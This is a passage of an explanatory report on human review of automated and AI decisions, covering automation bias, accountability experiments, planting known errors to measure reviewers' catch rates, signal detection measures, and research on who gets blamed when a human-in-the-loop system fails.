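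Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This pace alone doesn't prove that the reviews were hasty. Each review could have taken longer than 86 seconds, because many people can review targets in parallel, and they may have reviewed some before the war. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could cover in one eight-hour shift.

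If outdated intelligence led to the strike on the school, more time with the same file might not have prevented it. A reviewer would have needed new information, such as a recent photograph of the building. If somebody gave a warning that others ignored, that person had the information but not the power to stop the strike.

### What it costs to refuse

Reviewers with enough time and evidence may still defer to the system. EDPS points out that they may fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if it later turns out to have been right.

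Suppose the clerk thinks a suggested refusal is 70% likely to be wrong. If she grants the support instead, she has a 30% chance of being wrong, and her manager will ask why she ignored the software. If she confirms the refusal, there is a 70% chance that a family wrongly loses its support, but she can say that she followed the suggestion. As long as only an override can get her into trouble, confirming is safer for her, even if the office allows overrides.

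Expert reviewers can also lack authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades in line with schools' past results, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to EDPS the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### Answering for accuracy

An employer can also try to make reviewers more careful by asking them to justify their decisions. In Skitka's experiment with the monitoring aid, each student worked alone in a cubicle and answered to nobody. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the same kind of flight simulation to test whether accountability would reduce the errors. They told some students that they would have to justify one of four things afterwards: their overall performance, the accuracy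 of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked the moving target. A control group did not have to justify anything.

Students who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission, but accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit. This finding is relevant to scorecards like Cigna's and the targets for Robodebt notices, which made staff answerable for volume. Managers who hold reviewers accountable therefore need to specify what they are accountable for.

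Other experiments give mixed support. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

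Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) made some pilots accountable, but this did not significantly change those pilots' performance. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable did check the automation more, whichever group they had been in. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable.

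Reminding people that they are responsible seems to do less than making them explain themselves. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked participants to choose among job applicants with the help of an AI system. They warned one group that the system could make errors and reminded another that they were responsible for the decision. In the first task, the warned group clicked an average of 22 times in a detailed view of the data, compared with 14.5 for the reminded group and 12.5 for a control group. Individuals varied widely, but participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

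The effect of accountability may also wear off. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. In both, a researcher was present as an authority figure, and neither shows how long the effect lasts. In Wilkins's own experiment, half of the 40 participants expected an interview after a computer game. They played differently from the others, which suggests that accountability can affect behavior without an authority figure present. But the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last until the clerk's four-hundredth file of the month.

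### Six working rules

The housing office could turn all this into rules for the clerk's job.

| Rule | In the housing office |
|---|---|
| Cap the volume | She gets at most 18 files a day, and the rest wait or go to a colleague |
| Open the underlying file | She can read the documents and earlier letters, and can phone the applicant |
| Do not penalise overrides | Her manager looks into wrong confirmations as seriously as wrong overrides |
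| Name someone to escalate to | A senior colleague answers within an hour and can hold a letter |
| Practise without the machine | She decides two of the 18 files without ever seeing a suggestion |
| Let no reviewer gain from approval | Her pay and appraisal do not depend on files closed or money saved |

The cap makes sense because reviewers can't do twenty minutes of reading in six. Two studies also support it indirectly, though neither tested a cap. Clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer reminders when they got more of them per visit, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

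Making work less hectic may not be enough by itself to prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which prescribing software sometimes gave participants wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, neither interruptions nor greater complexity detectably increased participants' errors. This isn't evidence against the cap, because interruptions are a different problem from having too little time to read.

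Reviewers need access to the file because they can't catch an error that is visible only in a document they never see. Access alone isn't enough, since Skitka's students had perfectly accurate instruments in front of them and still followed most of the wrong directives.

Chan's loan experiment gives some support to the rule that reviewers should not gain from approval. A bonus tied to repayment made participants less willing to look at the AI's reasons, but the experiment did not measure how many errors they caught.

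The other three rules are based mainly on reasoning and on cases where their absence did harm. Managers in the Polish job centres discouraged advisers from changing the algorithm's category, but this doesn't prove that advisers who were free to change it would have chosen well. An escalation contact has to answer quickly, or the office will repeat the delays that ended Strom's trial. Reviewers should practise without the machine because, as Bainbridge argued, skills fade without use, but the figure of two files a day is a guess.

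The cap will probably meet the most resistance because it costs the most. If each clerk reviews at most 18 files a day, the office will need four clerks to review sixty, and it now has one. The office should include their salaries when it works out what the software will save.

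## Testing whether the check works

The housing office has changed the clerk's screen, her payment box and her workload, and it now wants to know whether she catches more errors. The easiest figure to get is how often she approves the software's proposals, because the software records every click.

### Two reviewers who approve 97%

Two reviewers can approve the same share of requests but catch very different shares of the harmful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses those 10 and 20 acceptable ones, while a careless reviewer refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless reviewer stops only 0.3 harmful requests on average.

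To tell these reviewers apart, the office needs both the catch rate and the rate of *wrongful refusals*, which is the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses. The careful reviewer catches 100% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2% of acceptable ones, while the careless reviewer catches 3% and wrongly refuses 3%. The catch rate alone is not enough, because someone who refuses 90% of requests at random catches 90% of the harmful ones.

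*Signal detection theory*, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, turns these rates into two other measures. It assumes that every request gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful requests seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer refuses whatever seems more suspicious than some threshold. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two kinds are in the reviewer's mind, and the *criterion* is where the reviewer sets the threshold:

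*sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful refusal rate)*

*criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful refusal rate)]*

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 2.3% becomes −2. A higher criterion means the reviewer is more reluctant to refuse. The table applies this to the 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful refusals | Sensitivity | Criterion | Harmful requests stopped | Acceptable requests refused |
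|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to refuse | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| Ready to refuse | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 8.4 | 157 |
| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 30 |

The reluctant reviewer and the ready one are equally good at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones. The reluctant reviewer, if made as ready to refuse as the other, would wrongly refuse about 40 more acceptable requests for each extra harmful one stopped. A manager who tells staff to be stricter may only make them readier to refuse. Better evidence or more time can raise sensitivity, so that a reviewer catches more harmful requests without refusing more acceptable ones.

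### People miss more of what they rarely see

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on how common the errors are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for target objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later experiments that found this "low-prevalence effect" with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

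Each kind of target seems to have its own miss rate, which rises as the target gets rarer. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed targets of different frequencies, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found an even larger gap in data from a phone game about baggage screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players missed 8% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

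Professionals also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in their work from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work.

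The radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated than in the clinic. But an office that tests its staff in a training session full of errors may still overestimate how many errors they catch at work, since these radiologists would have scored 88% in the session but 70% at work.

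People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not detectably change. The true increase may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger increases, a possible sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

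This reluctance is often reasonable. If only one request in 100 is harmful, a doubtful request is probably fine, and the table shows how many acceptable requests a reviewer who refused more readily would turn down. The reluctance becomes a problem when missing an error does far more harm than wrongly refusing a request.

This means improving the software could lower the clerk's catch rate even if she reads as carefully as before. These experiments tested people searching for things in pictures, so the size of the effect may differ for someone comparing payslips with a tenancy agreement.

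### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports test their screeners during normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes *threat image projection*, which many countries require. Software inserts an image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray picture of a real traveller's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

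The images measure the catch rate, and they may also improve it by making threats seem more common. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners miss rare targets too. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners in that study did better on a set of bags with many banned objects, and the improvement carried over when such objects became rare again.

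Becker and colleagues tested how planted targets affect students searching for one letter among similar ones. In their first experiment, 102 students found more of the real targets when the researchers planted extra ones, and they hardly ever reported a target that wasn't there. But the planted targets raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%, so an office that plants one error among dozens of files can't expect the same benefit.

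The benefit also did not extend to other kinds of target. When students looked for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding T but not O. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, which may explain the result. If an airport planted only guns, its screeners might not get better at finding explosives.

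Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also made people report more targets that weren't there. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. CREST, a British centre for security research, warns that fake images of threats may not look real enough to make threats seem more common. There is therefore a stronger case for using planted errors to measure how well people check than to improve their checking.

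### Planting errors in the clerk's work

To measure how often the clerk catches mistakes, the housing office can add *planted errors*, files with known mistakes, to the real files. One might contain a recommendation to refuse support to an invented applicant who qualifies.

1. Copy mistakes that the software has really made, such as counting a one-off payment as regular income. Include rare kinds of mistake, since a high catch rate for common ones reveals little about the others. The documents have to fit together. Evans and colleagues gave their old mammograms invented names and identity numbers but kept the true year of birth, and no radiologist reported recognising one.

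2. Block the file from taking effect. The software must not send a letter or a payment for a planted file, whatever the clerk clicks, and someone should test this block before the first file goes in. Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill.

3. Choose the times at random over the whole shift, including the last hour. If the planted files always arrive in the morning, they measure only how alert the clerk is in the morning.

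4. Plant some files in which the software is right. They show how often the clerk overrides it wrongly. Half of the planted mammograms were normal for this reason, and the radiologists wrongly reported 20% of those at work.

5. Reveal the planted file soon after the clerk has decided, and explain the mistake if she missed it. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every picture made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted errors alone avoids this.

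The office should keep planting errors at a steady rate. If it plants many in one month and then stops, the clerk may be more alert that month, and the result would overstate her usual catch rate.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the clerk catches 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%. Her long-run catch rate could be higher or lower, because 30 is a small sample. A common formula for the 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

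*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

where p is the observed share, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, the interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. The office can conclude that the clerk catches more than half of such errors, but it can't tell whether she misses one in ten or one in three.

Showing that misses are rare takes more planted errors. If the clerk missed 5% of them, her chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 catches without a miss are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that her miss rate is below 5%. If she misses one, she needs 92 catches out of 93.

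If the office plants one error every two working days, it reaches 30 in 12 weeks and 59 in about 24. At 20 minutes each, the first 30 files take ten hours of the clerk's time. Four clerks together would get through 30 in three weeks, but an average catch rate of 80% could come from two clerks who catch every error and two who catch 60%. Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts planted one dangerous command per tester, which is enough to measure a large group but gives almost no information about any one person.

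Comparing two designs also takes many planted errors. If a new screen raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the office needs about 80 planted errors for each screen to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement.

These calculations account only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high, even with 1,000 planted errors.

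The office can guard against this by having a senior colleague recheck some real files. Suppose the clerk correctly overrode the software in 24 of 1,000 files, and the colleague finds three errors in a sample of 100 from the other 976. That suggests the clerk missed about 29 errors in total, for a catch rate of 45%. But this sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 23% to 71%. Rechecking is less efficient than planting errors because most of the files contain no error, but it has the advantage of testing the clerk on real errors.

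### Evidence from ordinary records

Organisations can also look for signs of errors in records they already keep. For example, the *retract-and-reorder* measure from the hospital studies of confirmation steps counts orders that a doctor withdraws and soon places for another patient. Researchers checked the measure by phoning doctors shortly after the software flagged their orders.

The same method can find other mistakes. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) examined 21.4 million orders that clinicians at a large health system placed in one year. The clinicians withdrew 385,965 orders (1.8%) within half an hour. They then placed 11,537 of these for a different patient and 112,114 for the same patient with a detail changed, including 20,153 with a different dose. The housing office could likewise count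 payments that a clerk cancels and then re-enters for another tenant or with another amount.

A hospital could instead ask doctors why they withdrew an order, but the answers aren't very reliable. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed studies in which the reason doctors selected was accurate in 48% to 80% of cases.

Retract-and-reorder counts only mistakes that doctors notice themselves, so it can drop because doctors make fewer mistakes or because they notice fewer of them. Suppose doctors make 100 wrong-patient orders a month and notice 40. If they become less attentive and notice only 20, the measure falls by half, while the number of unnoticed errors rises from 60 to 80. The measure works best for comparing steps that prevent errors, provided doctors are equally likely to notice the remaining errors with each step.

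Mitchell and colleagues propose several other signs that a reviewer has stopped checking. Each can also have a harmless cause.

| Record | Possible warning | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per file | It falls while the approval rate stays the same, or long files take no longer than short ones | The clerk has become quicker with practice |
| Overrides and edits | They become rarer over the day or over the months | The software has improved |
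| Requests for more evidence | The clerk no longer asks for documents, even when a lot of money is at stake | The files have become more complete |

Very short review times are the most informative. A clerk who approves a 12-page file after four seconds can't have read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been on the phone. The office can use review times to decide where to look, and plant errors in files to find out whether the check is failing.

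### Surveillance, gaming and tests that staff recognise

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge individual performance. Testing staff without their knowledge would also damage trust. The radiologists in Evans's study had agreed to take part, although they didn't know which mammograms were planted. The housing office can likewise tell its clerks that it plants errors, what kinds it uses and who sees the results, without saying when the errors will appear.

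An office that wants to test its screen or its workload could report the results only for the whole team, but this would hide a clerk who catches almost nothing and needs help. A compromise is to show each clerk her own results and tell her manager only if they fall clearly below a level that everyone knows in advance. Ranking the clerk who caught 24 planted errors above a colleague who caught 20 of 30 would also be unfair, because the colleague's interval, from 49% to 81%, overlaps so much with hers.

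Mitchell and colleagues also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A clerk whose bonus depends on catching planted errors has a reason to override the software whenever she is in doubt. Her catch rate will then rise even though she is no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, so the office also has to count how often she overrides correct ones. Managers can game the test too, by planting obvious errors, so someone who isn't accountable for the result should choose which errors to plant.

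Clerks may learn to recognise planted files, for example because the invented applicants never phone. The office can check this by asking clerks to pick out the planted files from a mixed set. If they do better than chance, the catch rate measures how well they spot tests. The office then needs new planted files, perhaps made from old cases with the names changed.

### Proving it to an outsider

For an auditor, a measured catch rate is better evidence than an approval button, a training course or a written policy. But measuring it takes months, and the result applies only to the staff, software and workload at the time.

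The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI agents in banks by autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the agent would count as T3, even if its settings require approval for every step. The evidence would include approval times, edits, rejections and how people respond to wrong proposals that the bank plants and blocks before they take effect.

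Hsu and colleagues also say that how much an outsider can rely on such a claim depends on whether the bank bases it on its own documents, tests it itself or has an independent assessor test it. The claim lapses after a set period, or earlier if the bank changes something important, such as the AI model. This is a proposal without trial results, but the housing office could adopt the same rule and repeat its test whenever it updates the software or raises the clerk's daily limit.

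The office should decide what catch rate it needs before it sees the results. If 12% of the software's suggestions are wrong and the clerk catches 80% of those, 2.4% of her files, or about 24 in every 1,000, still end in a wrong decision. The office might accept that rate for reminders about missing documents, but for refusals of support it has to decide whether applicants need another safeguard.

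## Who is held responsible for the outcome

Suppose the clerk confirms a wrong refusal and the family loses its flat. Asking whether she is responsible can mean asking how much she contributed to the refusal, whether she feels that she made the decision, or whether other people blame her for it. The answers can differ, since she may have contributed almost nothing and feel that the computer decided, yet still be blamed because her name is on the letter.

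### How much the reviewer contributed

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's contribution with *entropy*, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. They define the person's share of responsibility as

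*Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)*

Z is the action that takes effect. The Y terms cover the machine's side: the data it collected (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selected (Yₛ). The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows all the Y terms. The person's share is 0 if no uncertainty remains, and 1 if knowing the Y terms doesn't help predict Z.

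Suppose the software suggests granting half of all applications and refusing the other half, and the clerk departs from the suggestion 3% of the time, whichever it is. The final decisions are then also half grants and half refusals, so H(Z) is one bit. Someone who knows the suggestion is left with

*−0.03 × log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 × log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits*

Her share is therefore about 0.19. The same calculation for other clerks gives:

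| How often the clerk departs from the suggestion | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 3% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

A clerk who tosses a coin for every file gets the full share of responsibility. A clerk who always does the opposite of what the software suggests gets none, because her decision can be predicted from the suggestion. The measure also doesn't account for whether a clerk is right to override the software. A clerk who overrides 3% of suggestions at random gets the same share, 0.19, as one who corrects 3% that are wrong, provided her corrections can't be predicted from the software's data.

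The result also depends on which files the office counts. If it counts only files with a suggested refusal, the suggestion never varies, so knowing it doesn't help predict the clerk's decision. Her share then comes out as 1, even if she overrides the suggestion in only one file in 100.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system that labels objects as targets or non-targets. The operator always has the final word, knows how good the system is and makes the best possible use of its advice. The operator's share still falls below 20% once the system's sensitivity, its ability to tell targets from non-targets, is more than twice the operator's. A sensible person mostly follows a much better machine, so formal authority alone doesn't give anyone a large share.

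This model leaves out time, so the share is the same whether the operator has to approve each shot or can veto it. For the Patriot crews, time accounted for much of the difference between approving and vetoing.

An operator has a larger share of the responsibility if they weigh the two kinds of mistake very differently from the system's designers. When the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, such a disagreement raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. The housing clerk might have a similar influence if she thinks a wrong refusal is far worse than a wrong grant and the software treats them as equally bad.

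A larger share of responsibility can make the result worse, as Douer and Meyer (2019) found in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, rejecting long rectangles and accepting short ones with the help of a red or green signal from a classification system. The two kinds of rectangle overlapped in length, and for half of the students they overlapped so much that the students could not tell them apart well on their own. Every student worked with both a weaker and a better system.

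| Student's own sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Share if the student uses the system optimally | Measured share | Sensitivity of student and system together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

Students with low sensitivity should have left nearly everything to the better system, keeping a share of only 12%. They took 46%, and their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, below the 2.3 the system reached alone. An employer who required reviewers to take a minimum share, to prove that people are in control, could therefore cause more errors.

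An average share also can't be used to determine who is responsible for a single refusal, because one event has no pattern of uncertainty to measure. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) start with the case of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, since many warning systems produce mostly false alarms.

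They propose asking how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew at the time:

*reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) ÷ e^U(best action)*

U is the value a person could expect from an action, given the information available at the time. Reasonableness is 1 if the person chose the best action and approaches 0 as the choice gets worse. However, it also depends on the unit of U. If the chosen action was €200 worse than the best one, reasonableness is practically 0 when U is in euros, but 0.82 when U is in thousands of euros. The people judging the case would have to agree on a scale beforehand.

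Suppose a clerk refused an applicant whose March income was over the limit only because of a one-off payment. If the clerk's screen showed only the total, refusing was reasonable given what she saw. If it also showed the payment, she should be able to explain why she counted it. To tell these cases apart months later, the office needs to know what was on her screen.

### Whether the reviewer feels responsible

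A person can control a decision and still feel that the computer made it. *Human agency and responsible computing* (Friedman and Kahn, 1992) discusses how the design of computer systems affects people's sense that they are the ones acting. Cummings cites a later reprint of this work for the claim that users who lose this sense may feel largely unaccountable for what they do with a computer. She calls an interface that distances users from their actions in this way a *moral buffer*.

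Cummings's example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a score used in intensive care. A former employee of the company behind it writes in InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?* that the software measured how ill adult patients were and predicted outcomes such as their risk of dying and length of stay. Its predictions are better for groups than for individual patients, and its designers recommended it only as one source of advice on whether to end life support. But she fears that busy staff will come to treat a usually accurate score as the decision. A doctor could then say that the computer had turned off the life support.

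Cummings presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that doctors felt this way about APACHE. Her other evidence is indirect. In one study, researchers interviewed 29 male computer science students about a computer's errors, and the students often held the computer at least partly responsible. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people refused to give electric shocks more often when they could see the person receiving them, but an experimenter gave the orders, not a computer. Cummings also criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because she thinks the dog could make planning an attack feel more like a game.

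In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific version of the idea. They asked 274 people recruited online to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos of the drone in trouble, for example because of bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one.

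In the first nine rounds, one of the remaining actions was always safe. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they felt.

Only the people left with a single action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, although the software had ruled out four actions for them.

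The people with one action also made the best decisions, but the experiment nearly guaranteed this. The only action they could select in the nine scored rounds was the safe one, so they could go wrong only by not selecting it. It is more surprising that people with two actions did not detectably outperform people with six, despite having fewer bad options.

Faas and colleagues conclude that a designer can remove unsuitable options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against *pseudo-choices*, which offer options but no real influence. In the last round of their experiment, nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people who had picked one of two useless actions felt more responsible than people who had clicked the only one available. Adding a second button to the clerk's screen might therefore make her feel responsible for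 refusals she still has no means of judging.

It is less clear whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. The study's summary reports no difference between groups in ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results report one between the groups with one and six actions. The participants were also not professional drone operators, and no real drone could crash. In the rectangle experiments, where people could see how often they were right, their sense of their own contribution mostly matched their measured share. So people don't always use the computer as an excuse, and when they feel less responsible, it may be because they had less control.

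### Whom other people blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often falls on the nearest person, even when that person had little control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page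 headline. It later emerged that a clogged pipe that helped start the accident had caused trouble for weeks beforehand, and that the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft lose lift. When the aircraft was at its steepest, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

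In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking was also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

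The operators did shut off the pumps, and the safety driver was looking down just before the crash. Elish does not claim they were blameless, but she argues that news coverage and official statements singled out their actions and gave much less attention to the people who had designed the controls, postponed repairs or disabled the brakes.

Elish's cases can't show how often this happens, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. She also describes a case in which newspapers blamed the computer instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The operators had no means of noticing the fault, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, when people look for someone to blame before they know the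 causes.

Surveys give her some support. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people hold drivers responsible for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged a supervisor more responsible when the AI worked under supervision than when it was fully autonomous. With the autonomous AI, they put more responsibility on everyone else who could be liable. This suggests that adding a reviewer may shift some of the blame away from an organisation, even if the reviewer cannot catch errors.

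### What mock jurors think of a doctor who disagrees with AI

In medicine, researchers can test this more directly by describing the same mistake to different people and changing only the part the AI played. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants read about radiologists being sued for missing an abnormality, in one case bleeding in the brain.

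| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein thinks that many people assume AI gets everything right, so learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

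Some of this extra blame may be fair, because a radiologist who has received a correct warning has more reason to look again than one who has received none. But jurors hear about a warning only after it has turned out to be right. If nine in ten of the AI's warnings are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses ten of them is right nine times, but a jury hears only about the tenth because the other nine patients have no reason to sue.

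This gives doctors a reason to follow the AI even when they doubt it. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein's colleague Grayson Baird says this caution causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests. The clerk has the same reason to follow a recommendation she doubts if she can get into trouble only for overriding it.

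The order of work also changes the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein's team gave 282 people a similar case, in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. About half read that the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist looked at it both before and after seeing the result. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. Penn State describes people as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase in these figures is 41%.

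The radiologist made the same mistake and caused the same harm to the patient in both versions. Someone who looks twice and still rejects a correct warning arguably deserves more blame. Participants may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care, but the researchers did not study their reasons. The experiment also can't separate the effect of looking twice from that of looking first without the AI, because the second version included both.

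For the housing office, this is another reason to have the clerk record her own view before she sees the software's conclusion. But less blame does not necessarily mean fewer errors. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, the order of these steps made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final answers. A hospital or office could adopt double reading to protect itself in court, with little benefit to its patients or applicants.

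AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice reduces blame when the AI also misses the abnormality. Real verdicts may differ, since these participants judged a short written case, while jurors hear witnesses from both sides and discuss the evidence.

### When a machine takes some of the blame

In other experiments, reported in *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), participants considered decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had provided input, even though they expected the AI to be less accurate in such matters. Advice from another person reduced the decision-maker's perceived responsibility by about as much.

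Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports on a survey in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor's decision to accept or reject an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow an AI's advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think.

These results can be reconciled with Bernstein's if people split the blame between a person and a machine that agreed, but put more of it on a person who rejected correct advice. Both reactions give people a reason to agree with the machine. Three Mile Island fits this pattern, since the operators had overridden an automatic safety system. The Uber driver is an exception, because her fault was that she did not step in.

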